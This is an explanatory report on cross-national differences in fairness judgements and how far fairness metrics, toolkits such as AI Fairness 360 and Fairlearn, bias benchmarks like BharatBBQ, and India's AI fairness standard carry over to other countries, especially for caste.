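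Tungodden, one of the economists, warned in Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* that people may not mean the same thing by luck. In some cultures, people believe that everything happens for a reason, and they may see a lottery winner as entitled to the prize. The researchers plan to study whether religion explains some of the difference between countries. In a later experiment, described in *Fair or Unfair?* (Urban, 2025), over 6,000 adults in Shanghai and Norway decided whether to equalise rewards between two children who had done the same task. The Norwegians were far more inclined to do so, which suggests that the difference does not depend on the recipients being adults.

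### Agreeing on fairness and disagreeing about the facts

The economists sort people's views into three types. Egalitarians reject inequality from either luck or merit, meritocrats accept it only from merit, and libertarians accept it from both. Because each person saw only one version of the experiment, the economists couldn't classify individuals, but they could estimate the share of each type. If 30% of a country's respondents accepted inequality when a lottery decided, and 80% accepted it when performance did, the estimate would be 30% libertarians, 50% meritocrats and 20% egalitarians.

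None of these types corresponds to a single fairness metric. Two meritocratic managers choosing among the 150 applicants could use different metrics because they disagree about why group B has fewer qualified members. One believes that group B's members had the same chances as others but made less use of them, so she chooses equal opportunity. The other believes that they had the bad luck to be born near poor schools, so he chooses demographic parity as a correction.

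The survey of metrics could not separate disagreement about fairness from disagreement about the causes of inequality. Respondents learned that men had sold more than women in the past, but not why, and they may have assumed a reason based on their own country. A Frenchwoman who blamed prejudiced customers and an American who didn't might choose different metrics even if they had the same idea of fairness. In their 2020 presentation, Almås and colleagues reported that people in richer countries were more likely to attribute inequality to background factors, such as luck and family opportunities. They also found no correlation between people's beliefs about causes and their choices in the experiment, so a designer can't infer one from the other.

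If the disagreement is about facts, better evidence on why group B has so few qualified members might reduce it. A disagreement about principles of fairness would be harder to resolve, and a firm would have to decide whose principle to follow. Researchers could find out how much of the disagreement is of each kind by repeating the survey and telling respondents what caused the gap.

Some principles don't appear in either study. In a 1984 comparison, Berman and colleagues asked Americans and Indians how a company should divide a bonus among its employees. According to Maricopa Community Colleges' *Social Fairness*, a chapter in a psychology textbook, the Americans divided it by each person's contribution and the Indians by need. This can be consistent with the later finding that Indians readily let a lottery winner keep all the money, because participants in that experiment knew nothing about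 the workers' needs and so couldn't give more to the poorer one.

The comparison is over 40 years old and used a single scenario, so it is weak evidence of what Indians think now. But it shows how a survey can miss a principle by leaving it out. All four metrics compare numbers or rates of selection, and none accounts for need. An Indian respondent who thought a job should go to the applicant whose family had no other income could express that view only by proposing a different rule.

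### Children and unequal treats

Studies of children suggest which parts of fairness are widespread and which depend more on upbringing. In *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*, Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015) tested 866 pairs of children aged four to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the US. The children in each pair sat facing each other while an experimenter set out small food treats. One child could accept the offer or reject it, leaving both with nothing.

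Some offers gave each child one treat. Others gave the deciding child one and the partner four, or the reverse. Every offer gave the deciding child at least one treat, so if children rejected unequal offers more often than equal ones, they were giving up treats to avoid inequality.

Children in all seven places studied came to reject offers that gave them less than their partner. This began by the age of four to six in the US and Canada, but only by ten in Mexico. Children in only three places, the US, Canada and Uganda, also came to reject offers that gave them more than their partner, and this began later in childhood.

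The behaviour common to all the societies is ambiguous. A child who gives up one treat to stop a partner getting four may be enforcing a rule of fairness, or may just not want to fall behind a rival. Blake and colleagues consider both explanations. Children's willingness to reject an advantage is better evidence of concern for treating others fairly, and it varied between societies. People whom a rule favours need the same restraint to support a constraint that would leave them with fewer jobs.

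The seven places are not national samples. The Mexican children came from a Maya community of about 500 people, and the Canadian children from a town of 4,000. The Ugandan villages had schools with frequent Western visitors, which might have influenced the children. Maricopa Community Colleges' textbook also describes a study by Paulus (2015), in which Ugandan children aged six and seven tended to hand out an extra item unequally, while South African and American children of that age more often threw it away. The Ugandan children in the two studies differed in age and did different tasks, so the results may not conflict. But a designer who read only one study could get the wrong idea of a Ugandan norm.

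### Where researchers have asked about algorithms

People may also judge an algorithm differently from a person who is sharing out money, though most of the evidence on this is American. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 39 studies of how fair people consider automated decisions.

| Where researchers collected the data | Studies |
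|---|---|
| United States | 23 |
| United Kingdom | 2 |
| Netherlands | 2 |
| Germany | 1 |
| South Korea | 1 |
| China | 1 |
| Several countries | 4 |
| Not stated | 5 |

Of the 30 studies set in one named country, 28 came from Western democracies, though the review covered only publications in English and may have missed research in other languages. The topics were also narrow. Eleven studies concerned criminal justice, often the American practice of scoring defendants before trial, and seven concerned work. This literature mostly covers what Americans think of American courts and employers, so it is of limited use to a designer in Lagos.

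*A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (Rasel, Amlan and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey designed for Bangladesh, in Bangla and English. It covers five everyday uses of algorithms, including ride-sharing apps, beauty filters and targeted advertising. The researchers aimed for 450 to 500 people, at least a quarter of them from rural areas, with paper forms and spoken help for those who needed it. This improves on an online panel, which leaves out people without internet access.

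The researchers were still collecting data when they published the survey's design. They reported a preliminary impression, without giving figures, that people worried about bias and wanted more control over the systems they used. The survey also doesn't ask people to choose between metrics, so even its full results couldn't be compared directly with those from France or Japan. For now its main contribution is a questionnaire that researchers elsewhere can adapt.

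### Countries, people and cases

Judgements of fairness differ greatly between countries on some questions. China and Norway are at opposite extremes on whether to redistribute money allocated by lottery, and AlphaGalileo reports that most people in China and India opposed redistributing gains from luck. Differences on fairness metrics are less certain because so few respondents passed the test. People within each country also disagree a lot on both topics.

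Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden compared Americans with Norwegians in an earlier version of the six-dollar experiment. Americans accepted more inequality, but people in both countries found it much more acceptable when it was based on merit. The countries had similar shares of meritocrats and differed mainly because the US had more libertarians and Norway more egalitarians. Both countries had all three types, so a rule that suited the typical Norwegian would still seem unfair to many other Norwegians. The 2025 working paper also found substantial support for libertarian and egalitarian views in many of the 60 countries.

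People's circumstances explain some of this. Norwegian 15-year-olds from poor and less educated families are more often egalitarian than their classmates. Most Norwegian children are egalitarian in the fifth grade but meritocratic from the seventh grade on. In an American experiment that Almås and colleagues describe in their 2022 review, researchers randomly assigned three- and four-year-olds to a full-time preschool, a programme for their parents, or neither. More than two years later, the preschool group was more egalitarian than the group that received neither. If a year or so of preschool can change what children consider fair, national averages may also shift as schools and incomes change.

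Income per head accounts statistically for slightly less than 40% of the variation between countries in the share of meritocrats (the correlation is 0.62). In *Moral Universalism*, Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2022) surveyed 64,000 people in 60 countries on a related question, whether people owe strangers the same treatment as those close to them, and also found large variation within and between countries. This matters for hiring because a fairness constraint requires the employer to be impartial between groups, while someone who feels a strong duty to relatives or neighbours may see nothing wrong in preferring them.

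People in the same country also judge fairness differently depending on the facts of the case. Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, asked 200 Americans how a loan officer should divide $50,000 between two applicants. When the applicants' repayment rates were 55% and 50%, people thought an equal split was fairer than giving everything to the applicant more likely to repay. When the rates were 90% and 10%, they thought the opposite. Dividing the money in proportion to the repayment rates was generally the most popular option.

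The researchers then repeated the experiment with 1,800 other Americans and told them each applicant's race. When the repayment rates were 70% and 40%, people rated an equal split fairer than giving all the money to the applicant more likely to repay, but only when that applicant was white. The researchers took this as some support for affirmative action. Even within one country, judgements of fairness depended on the gap between the applicants' repayment rates and the race of the applicant who stood to gain.

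Research on metrics shows a similar pattern, with Americans preferring a different metric in each of three studies. In the two earlier studies that Sasaki and colleagues reviewed, people mostly preferred demographic parity for predicting crime and skin cancer, and slightly preferred equalized odds for assessing the risk of child abuse. The Americans whom Sasaki and colleagues surveyed preferred equal opportunity. However, the earlier studies were small, with 100 and 12 participants, and they offered different choices.

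Sasaki and colleagues also found that most respondents in every country changed their answer at least once across the three cases. The share who chose the same option every time ranged from 30% in the US to 40% in Japan. If everyone had picked at random from the five options, only 4% would have done so, so many people had some steady preference.

The researchers were surprised that answers about hiring and employee awards were not more alike, since both cases were about men and women in sales. One possible reason is that men had the better sales record in the hiring case, while women had it in the awards case. Compared with equal opportunity, demographic parity would therefore give women more jobs but fewer awards. Someone who wanted women to do well would have a reason to choose demographic parity for hiring and equal opportunity for awards.

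The fairness metric people choose for one decision is a poor guide to the one they would choose for another. Among the American respondents, 56% chose a different metric for employee awards than for hiring.

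## How much of a global fairness toolkit carries over

Once a firm has chosen a metric for a decision, it will probably download a fairness toolkit to calculate it instead of writing its own software. Besides formulas, the toolkit includes a format for describing groups, methods for reducing the gaps between them, example data and sometimes a suggested limit on how large a gap may be. The formulas work as well in Mumbai as in Chicago, but much of the rest needs changing.

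### What the user supplies and what comes back

The two best-known toolkits, both free Python libraries, are AI Fairness 360, which IBM released in 2018, and Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft and is now a community project. According to *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018), users of IBM's toolkit must load a table with one row per person and mark the outcome column, the value that counts as a good outcome, and the protected attribute column. They must also say which groups are "privileged", meaning historically advantaged.

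The software can then calculate 71 metrics, including the disparate impact ratio and the gap in selection rates among qualified people. It also offers nine methods for reducing gaps. One of the simplest, reweighing, gives each past record a weight that depends on the person's group $g$ and outcome $y$:

$$w(g,y)=\frac{P(G=g)\,P(Y=y)}{P(G=g,\ Y=y)}$$

Suppose a firm trains a model on past records of the 150 applicants. Half of group A and a fifth of group B are qualified. The firm gives each qualified member of group B a weight of 2 and each unqualified member 0.75. In group A, qualified members get 0.8 and unqualified members get 1.2. In the weighted data, 40% of each group is qualified, so the model is less likely to learn to count membership of group B against an applicant.

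Fairlearn needs the real outcomes, the model's predictions and a column of groups. It returns the chosen metric for each group and the gap between groups. The user doesn't have to name a privileged group. Fairlearn can also train a model under a fairness constraint.

None of this arithmetic depends on the country. Defenders of the toolkits point out that the code accepts any attribute the user supplies, and Bellamy and colleagues list caste as an example alongside race, gender and religion. Six of that paper's 18 authors worked at IBM's laboratories in New Delhi and Bangalore, so the toolkit is not purely American.

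Barcomb, Licorish and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Fair is Software Fairness Testing?* that the metrics themselves carry Western values. They also object that testers often use the majority's results as the benchmark, which makes any difference in another group look like a deficiency. Their position paper includes no experiments, and users can avoid some of the problem by choosing another benchmark or comparing every pair of groups. Their argument is more convincing about test data, where other researchers have measured the effect.

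### Filling in the group column

*Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022) reports that IBM recommends AI Fairness 360 only for allocation or risk assessment problems with well-defined protected attributes. Caste is hard to define in a single data column because India has thousands of caste identities and hundreds of regional ones, and Bhatt and colleagues found no authoritative source that lists them all.

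A designer can fall back on broad official categories, such as Scheduled Castes and Other Backward Classes (OBCs). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which includes audit exercises for India, takes base rates by caste category from the census and a national health survey. But broad categories can hide a gap. Suppose the firm satisfies demographic parity by giving 20 jobs to group A's 100 applicants and ten to group B's 50. Group B consists of 30 OBC applicants, who get nine of the ten jobs, and 20 Dalits, who get one. The toolkit reports a perfect ratio of 1 between groups A and B, although a Dalit applicant had only a quarter of group A's chance of a job.

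The software would detect this if the user entered the two communities separately. The user would then have to decide whether OBCs count as privileged, since they rank above Dalits but below Brahmins. A setting with two values works better for comparing men and women than for comparing groups in a hierarchy.

Datasets often have no caste column, so an auditor has to guess people's groups from other information. In the United States, researchers can use names to estimate race with census data and gender with Social Security records. Bhatt and colleagues found no comparable large resource for India. But Indian names can still indicate a person's group. For example, the surnames Goyal and Agarwal are common among the Baniya, a caste that many Indians stereotype as business-minded.

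Deleting the caste column doesn't stop a model from inferring caste from surnames. Deng and colleagues watched 11 practitioners work on a fairness problem, and seven of them tried to make their model fair by removing features such as sex or address. None of the seven considered whether other features might reveal the same information. An Indian team that made this mistake would also lose the column it needed to detect the resulting bias.

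### When the law restricts the data

In other countries the groups may be easier to name but harder to record in data. France's Constitutional Council ruled in 2007 that studies of discrimination may use objective facts about people but can't be based on ethnic origin or race. A French employer could therefore easily use a toolkit to check for gender bias, but would struggle to check for ethnic bias. It might compare applicants by birthplace instead, which would miss discrimination against people born in France to immigrant parents. A data scientist in Sweden who took part in Deng and colleagues' study said that datasets there seldom include race either.

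The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems, including hiring software, process sensitive data such as ethnic origin when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do this only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work, and they must restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it afterwards. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them.

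A provider may be allowed to use sensitive data but not have it. If applicants have never stated their ethnicity, the provider has to ask them or estimate it, and some applicants will reasonably refuse to tell an employer. Fairlearn's code would run in Paris without changes, but the firm might have no ethnicity data to put in the group column.

### Where the 0.8 limit came from

IBM also built a web demonstration of AI Fairness 360, which used colours to show which values counted as fair. For the disparate impact ratio, the fair range ran from 0.8 to 1.25 (1 divided by 0.8). The lower limit comes from the four-fifths rule in the employee selection guidelines that four American federal agencies adopted in 1978.

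Elizabeth Anne Watkins and colleagues have criticised fairness software for treating this rule of thumb as the legal test of discrimination. American courts consider more than the ratio. An employer with a low ratio can defend its selection test by showing that the job requires it, and the applicants can reply that another test would work as well and exclude fewer of them. A firm in Chicago that relies on the 0.8 limit may therefore misjudge its legal position.

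The limit also works poorly for decisions unlike hiring. Suppose a welfare office approves 96% of claims from group A and 80% from group B. The ratio is 0.83, so the office passes. But it refuses 4% of group A's claims and 20% of group B's, so group B's claims are five times as likely to be refused. In any country, when most people get the good outcome, the ratio of approval rates can look acceptable even if refusals fall mainly on one group.

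Agarwal and Agarwal (2022) say in *A Seven-Layer Model for Standardising AI Fairness Assessment* that tolerance for bias varies by case and by region. Avinash Agarwal works at the government body that wrote India's fairness standard. The paper proposes a checklist on which developers record, among other things, how they decided on their limits. Filling it in would at least show a designer who had kept the software's default limit of 0.8 that nobody had chosen it.

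### The examples people copy

A toolkit's defaults and examples matter because people in a hurry use them. In Deng and colleagues' study, 11 practitioners had to predict which pupils in Portuguese schools needed extra tutoring. Thinking aloud as they worked, they explored AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn for the first time and then applied one of them. Most copied code from the tutorials, and only one tried to reason through what the choice of metric or sensitive features might imply.

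Some participants also changed the problem to fit the software. Seven had first set out to predict a number, but five of them switched to a yes-or-no prediction after seeing that the toolkits supported it better. The sample was only 11 people, ten of whom worked in the United States or Europe. In an accompanying survey, 14 of the 24 people who answered the question said they would look for the fastest solution to a fairness problem.

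Five of the seven datasets that IBM included in AI Fairness 360 at launch are American, one is German and one is Portuguese, so someone who follows the toolkit's examples will mostly practise on American data. Bellamy and colleagues tested its methods for reducing bias on three of the datasets, which cover American incomes, German loans and American defendants. On the income data, reweighing reduced the gaps between groups without much loss of accuracy. The improvement was smallest on the German data, possibly because it has only 1,000 records. An Indian lender with different data can't assume that the same method will work best.

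Participants in Deng and colleagues' study liked a dashboard from the Fairlearn project that they could show to coworkers, but the project had already stopped developing it. They also wanted more guidance, and standards bodies now provide some. A standard from the engineers' association IEEE (2025) sets out recognised definitions of fairness, formulas for measuring them and detailed test procedures. A draft European standard, summarised in StandICT.eu's *AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems*, covers bias in both data and systems. This includes any bias that a system's provider and user have specified as unwanted, so companies still make part of the decision.

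The example data has changed less. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, students can audit a lending platform or hiring tool in India, and they must name the protected groups and justify their fairness criterion. But they practise reducing bias with AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn on the same American income data and German loan data.

### American names and Indian names

A fairness test for language models needs words that stand for groups, and Bhatt and colleagues showed that the choice of words can change the result. They began with English sentences that mentioned an Indian identity, such as "Gujarati people love food", and replaced that identity with others. A widely used model then rated how positive each sentence was. Because only the identity changed, any difference in the ratings came from the model's associations with the identities.

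The words "Dalit", "OBC" and "Muslim" lowered the ratings. "Hindu" did too, even though Hinduism is India's majority religion, while "Jain" and "Christian" raised them. Among the regional terms, those for Mizoram and Telangana had some of the most negative effects and those for Rajasthan and Gujarat some of the most positive. The researchers used an existing method and had to supply only the Indian terms.

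Their next test compared two models that fill in missing words, Google's multilingual BERT (mBERT) and MuRIL. MuRIL has the same design but was trained on more Indian text, and it is much better at recognising names in Indian languages. The researchers put men's and women's names into sentences with a gap, had each model suggest words for it, and counted the suggestions significantly associated with one gender. They ran the test once with 300 American names, such as Mary and John, and once with 300 Indian names, such as Pooja and Rahul.

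MuRIL looked less biased than mBERT when tested with the American names, but more biased with the Indian names. A developer in Bangalore who used the American list would have picked the wrong model for users with names like Pooja and Rahul.

The likely explanation is that a model can't stereotype a name it barely recognises. MuRIL had learned more about Indian names, including which activities people associate with men and women. A low score on this test can therefore mean that a model recognises few of the names, not that it is fair. The result concerns gender only, and both models are far older and simpler than today's chatbots. But another of the researchers' tests found a similar pattern for region and religion. Six Indian annotators identified stereotypes, such as that Biharis are labourers, and MuRIL suggested the stereotyped word more often than mBERT did.

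The researchers also tried to collect stereotypes about caste and gender identity, but the results were unreliable. They thought the annotators might not know enough about the lives of people in these groups. The researchers could replace a list of American names by searching Wikipedia, but they needed different people to supply the knowledge for a test of caste bias.

### Rewriting a bias test for India

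*BharatBBQ* (Tomar, Sahoo and Bhattacharyya, 2025) adapts BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, to include caste. The original BBQ was built around American stereotypes. A typical item describes two people from different groups and asks which of them did something. In one version the description doesn't say, so the right answer is "unknown", and a model that names the stereotyped person is guessing from the stereotype. In another version the description gives the answer, which shows whether the model follows the stereotype even when the facts contradict it.

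The researchers collected 241 responses from across India through an open online form about the stereotypes people had noticed. They kept only those that at least three people mentioned, added others from earlier research, and looked for news reports or studies to confirm each one, which left 307 stereotypes. They kept an American template, the pattern for a set of questions, only if its stereotype was on the list.

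| Category | American templates kept unchanged | Altered | Dropped | New Indian templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender identity | 25 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Physical appearance | 23 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Socio-economic status | 23 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nationality | 23 | 0 | 2 | 11 |
| Age | 22 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Disability | 21 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Religion | 15 | 2 | 8 | 11 |
| Sexual orientation | 12 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Caste | – | – | – | 25 |
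| Region | – | – | – | 41 |
| Gender combined with age, region or religion | – | – | – | 43 |
| Total | 164 | 20 | 16 | 139 |

In the eight categories the two tests share, 82% of the American templates carried over unchanged. Stereotypes about gender, age and poverty seem to carry over well. Those about religion did so less well, and the researchers dropped items about Jewish people because there is little antisemitism in India. Some changes were small, such as replacing an American supermarket with an Indian one. In a question about terrorism, the researchers substituted Pakistan for countries that Americans associate with it.

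The 82% figure excludes race, which the researchers removed as a category, and doesn't measure what the American test was missing. The 139 new templates make up 43% of BharatBBQ and include all its questions about caste and region. A company that ran only the original BBQ in India would get quite a good test of most of what BBQ covers but would learn nothing about caste.

The finished test has 49,108 questions in each of eight languages. Tomar and colleagues used it on five families of open language models and found bias in every language, often more in Indian languages than in English. They wrote the questions in English, translated them with software, translated them back to check the meaning, and corrected poor matches by hand. Even so, a model that understands Hindi less well may fall back on stereotypes more often, so some of the difference may come from weak language skills. The cause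 makes little difference to a Hindi speaker who gets a prejudiced answer, but a developer would need to know it to fix the problem.

An online form also reaches only people with internet access, and respondents didn't have to give their caste. The list may therefore be a better record of the stereotypes that educated Indians have noticed than of those that Dalits experience.

Tests of OpenAI's models found caste bias too. In October 2025 MIT Technology Review reported that GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, chose the stereotyped answer in 80 of 105 sentences about caste. In one, it had to choose whether a sewage cleaner was a Dalit or a Brahmin. GPT-4o, an older model, had refused to answer much more often. The result shows that GPT-5 had learned the stereotypes and that its safety training didn't stop it from using them. It doesn't show how often GPT-5 would bring up caste unprompted, because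 the sentences offered no neutral option like BBQ's "unknown".

A month later OpenAI released its own Indian benchmark. *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes 2,278 questions in 12 languages, written with 261 Indian experts on subjects from food to law and ethics. The experts also wrote the criteria for a good answer, and another model checks each response against them. IndQA measures how well a model answers questions about Indian culture, not whether it treats Indians of different castes alike. A model could explain the history of caste perfectly and still label the sewage cleaner a Dalit without evidence. MuRIL encoded more information about Indian names and also more stereotypes about them, which is a reason not to treat cultural knowledge as a sign of fairness.

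### India's fairness standard

India has also produced a national procedure for testing fairness. In 2023 the Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a technical body in the Department of Telecommunications, published a standard for assessing and rating AI systems. It followed a public consultation that, according to Digital Policy Alert, aimed at a voluntary assessment. Agarwal, Kumar and Nene (2025), in *Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard*, describe its three steps:

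1. The assessor fills in a questionnaire about the data, the model and how people will use the system, which gives a high, medium or low risk of bias.
2. The assessor chooses fairness metrics and sets a limit for each one, according to the use.
3. The assessor tests the system in various scenarios and compares the results for different groups.

The second step fixes one problem with the 0.8 default, because someone has to choose a limit for the case at hand. But the metrics are the familiar ones, such as the gap in selection rates, either overall or among qualified people. Agarwal and colleagues list race, gender and age as examples of protected attributes, but not caste. The standard also covers only tabular data and models trained on labelled examples, so it doesn't yet apply to chatbots.

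What the standard adds to the usual metrics is a way to combine them. The Bias Index summarises the gaps for one protected attribute, and the Fairness Score summarises the indexes for all of them:

$$BI_i=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(M_{ij}-M'_j\right)^2}\qquad\qquad FS=1-\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}BI_i^{\,2}}$$

Here $M_{ij}$ is the value of metric $j$ for attribute $i$, $M'_j$ is the value it should have, $n$ is the number of metrics, and $m$ is the number of attributes. A Fairness Score near 1 means little bias.

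A single score is easy to put on a certificate, but it hides the choice between metrics. *Nishpaksh* (Hindi for "impartial"; Prakash, Prasad and Agarwal, 2026) presents a tool that carries out the standard's three steps. The paper's results table uses five metrics, including the disparate impact ratio minus 1. For this ratio, the tool divides the privileged group's selection rate by the other group's, the reverse of the usual American practice. The table below applies the five metrics to the 150 applicants, with group A as the privileged group and a target of zero for each metric.

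| Rule for filling the 30 places | Fairness Score with A's rate divided by B's | Fairness Score with B's rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative parity | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Demographic parity | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.33 | 0.72 |

Equal opportunity ranks last with the tool's ratio and first with the ratio inverted, although the same people get the jobs. This happens because 2.5 is much further from 1 than 0.4 is, even though both ratios describe the same gap. Someone who read only the final score would not know that it depended on which group's rate was the numerator.

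Nishpaksh was meant to suit India better than global toolkits do. Prakash and colleagues name caste, region and economic background as sources of bias there, and say the tool accounts for Indian demographic attributes and features that indirectly reveal them. However, they tested it only on COMPAS, a dataset of American defendants, by race and sex. That test shows that the software runs, but it can't show how the tool handles thousands of castes, a surname that reveals caste, or a woman who borrowed in her brother's name.

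The published results also have errors. The researchers compare a "fair" model with one they deliberately left biased by race, and say the fair model came closest to equality. But in their table, selection rates differ between groups by 18.7 percentage points for the fair model and only 10.6 for the biased one, and the fair model also looks worse on the other four metrics. With targets of zero, the fair model's Bias Index would be 0.38 and the biased model's 0.18. The tool's formula instead uses the fair model's own results as the targets, so that model gets a perfect score however large its gaps are. Someone may have mislabelled the columns, but an auditor should not rely on the scores until the researchers have corrected them.

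Nishpaksh improves on the procedure of the global toolkits by taking the user through a questionnaire before any calculation, estimating each metric's uncertainty, and producing a report in the standard's format. Practitioners in Deng and colleagues' study had asked for this kind of help. Nishpaksh's definitions of fairness are the same as the global toolkits'.

The Bureau of Indian Standards (2022) reused international work more directly. It proposed a national standard on AI bias identical to an existing report by ISO/IEC (2021), which includes equalized odds among its measures, and prepared the Indian edition in 2024. Neither Indian body seems to have found the standard metrics unusable. Indian institutions have so far adapted the paperwork around the metrics more than the metrics themselves, even though India's reservation quotas would have given them a different kind of constraint to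 start from.

Agarwal and Nene (2025) report in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* that certification under the telecom standard was still at an early stage. One proposal is for leading universities to set up laboratories to assess AI systems, since universities are less likely than companies to have a conflict of interest. Companies would submit their systems voluntarily.

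## Does asking people yield a constraint that can be used

India's standard, like the global toolkits, leaves an assessor to choose the metrics and the limits. Since 2021, several research teams have instead asked the people affected, mostly about loans. A lender can use the results only if people understand what they are choosing and roughly agree. An engineer then has to turn their answers into a rule.

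### Adjusting a loan model by hand

*Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness* (Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues, 2021) tested whether untrained people could make a model fairer without learning any metrics. The researchers trained a model on 1,000 past loan decisions from a financial company, using 26 attributes, including whether the applicant was a citizen or a foreigner. The disparate impact ratio for foreigners was 0.854 in the company's decisions and 0.718 in the model's.

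The researchers recruited people online and paid them £3.50 for about half an hour. Participants looked through the model's decisions on 300 applications, marked some as fair or unfair, and could drag a bar to change how much each attribute counted for a particular applicant. They couldn't see the effects of their changes, which the researchers calculated afterwards. The researchers left out 155 people who had rushed, ignored the tool or skipped a questionnaire, and analysed the responses of the other 388.

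Of these, 230 suggested changes. Averaging their changes raised the ratio from 0.718 to 0.814, just above the four-fifths mark. Taken individually, half of the 230 people's changes raised the ratio, to an average of 0.91, and half lowered it, to an average of 0.63. The increases were about twice as large as the decreases, which may be why averaging helped. A bank that asked only a handful of customers could easily have made its model worse.

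Participants marked decisions about foreigners as unfair more often than decisions about citizens. But those who raised the ratio and those who lowered it gave nationality similar weights, and differed mainly on attributes such as credit risk and loan type. More than half of the "unfair" marks went to citizens whose loans the model had approved, and only 14% to foreigners it had rejected. About a quarter of participants said they were judging whether applicants could afford the loan, so some may have been objecting to careless lending. The researchers measured success with a ratio that participants hadn't chosen, so its rise to 0.814 doesn't show that participants got the lending rule they wanted.

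The study also didn't give the bank a rule for setting the weights for new applicants, because participants changed the weights one applicant at a time and the researchers averaged them separately for each of the 300 applications.

Nakao and colleagues also reported cultural differences, but the evidence is weak. Of the 388 participants, 345 came from Europe and only two from Asia. The researchers gave each person their country's scores on six dimensions rather than measuring individual values. Geert Hofstede, who devised the dimensions, began by surveying IBM employees in the 1970s. Every Portuguese participant therefore counted as high on uncertainty avoidance, or discomfort with ambiguity, although Hofstede had warned against using his scores to describe individuals.

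The researchers then compared people from high-scoring and low-scoring countries on each dimension. They made 18 comparisons, covering six dimensions and three measures of how people judged the decisions, and five were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about one, so some of the differences may be real. But the researchers also ran many more tests on how people used the tool, and an overall test found no significant difference in the share of decisions judged unfair ($p=0.151$), though it did find one in the number judged unfair ($p=0.013$). All the cultural groups raised the disparate impact ratio, to between 0.79 and 0.89. These results would not justify using different weights in Lisbon and Stockholm.

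### Teaching people the metrics

Three later studies, by overlapping teams from the University of Glasgow and Fujitsu, took the opposite approach and explained the metrics to participants. Each used the same public dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants and recruited people without AI training. In *EARN Fairness*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) had participants rank eight metrics and then negotiate in teams. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) asked participants which characteristics needed protection, and which metric and limit suited each one. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) helped participants write their own criteria.

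| Study | People analysed | Time per person | What they produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation (*EARN Fairness*) | 18 | 2 hours | A personal ranking, then a team agreement |
| Matching (*I think this is fair*) | 26 | About 110 minutes | A metric and a limit for each characteristic |
| Own criteria (*Empowering Affected Individuals*) | 18 | About 95 minutes | 47 criteria |

People can learn this material. Those who wrote their own criteria averaged 88.9 out of 100 on a ten-question test afterwards, while most respondents in the four-country survey failed theirs. But the tests were different, and the people writing criteria had a researcher beside them throughout. Even with that help, eight of the 18 people in the negotiation study found the software mentally demanding. The participants were also well educated (29 of the 30 people recruited for the matching study had a university degree),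 so the results are a poor guide to how a farmer with little schooling would manage.

Once people understood the options, they favoured metrics that companies seldom use. In the negotiation study, seven participants put conditional statistical parity first. It requires equal selection rates among people who share some relevant characteristic $L$, such as the same type of job:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid L=l,\ G=A)=P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid L=l,\ G=B)\quad\text{for every value } l$$

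If $L$ indicated whether someone is qualified, this would be equalized odds. Participants liked comparing people in similar circumstances, but one objected that age affects a person's credit history. Comparing only people with the same credit history could therefore hide a bias against the young.

Six people chose counterfactual fairness, under which changing an applicant's gender or age must not change the decision. Five chose consistency, a measure of Dwork's rule that similar individuals should be treated similarly. Two people couldn't decide between these and put both first. Nobody put demographic parity first, and in the matching study nobody chose it for any characteristic.

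In earlier American studies, people often preferred demographic parity. The difference is probably partly due to the studies offering different options. The four-country survey, for instance, offered none of the three favourites here.

The matching study also let its 26 participants choose which characteristics to protect, and their choices went well beyond the usual ones. The most common were gender and being a foreign worker, chosen by 21 people each, followed by age, chosen by 20. Fifteen people also wanted to protect applicants from discrimination based on whether they had given a telephone number, and one of them called using this in a credit decision "nonsense". Twelve chose the number of dependants. Together, participants chose all 20 characteristics in the data except the size of the loan.

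Most of them also wanted different metrics for different characteristics. One person chose equal opportunity for foreign workers, conditional statistical parity for gender and consistency for credit history. A toolkit can calculate all three, but training one model to satisfy them together is much harder.

### Rules about treatment and procedure

When people wrote their own criteria, only 15 of the 47 used a single existing metric. Another eight combined existing metrics, and six were new formulas for comparing outcomes. The largest group, 18 criteria from 12 people, consisted of procedural rules about which information the model may use and how much each piece may count.

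One participant wanted credit history and savings to affect the decision, gender and age to have no effect, and credit history to count for more than anything else. If $\omega$ is the weight the model gives to a characteristic, part of this rule is

$$\omega_{\text{gender}}=0,\qquad \omega_{\text{age}}=0,\qquad \omega_{\text{credit history}}>\omega_f\ \text{ for every other characteristic } f$$

The standard group metrics can't express this rule, because it doesn't specify how many people from each group get a loan. The firm with 150 job applicants could obey a similar rule and still give all 30 places to group A. An engineer can easily check such a rule in a simple model, where each characteristic has a single weight, but not in a large neural network. Other information, such as a surname, may also defeat the rule. The participants were describing what they thought was a decent procedure,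 and a designer who wanted to honour that would probably need an outcome metric as well.

Three other criteria limited the share of creditworthy applicants whom the model refused, without comparing groups. Someone who favors such a criterion would object to a model that refused 40% of creditworthy applicants in every group, even though that model satisfies equal opportunity.

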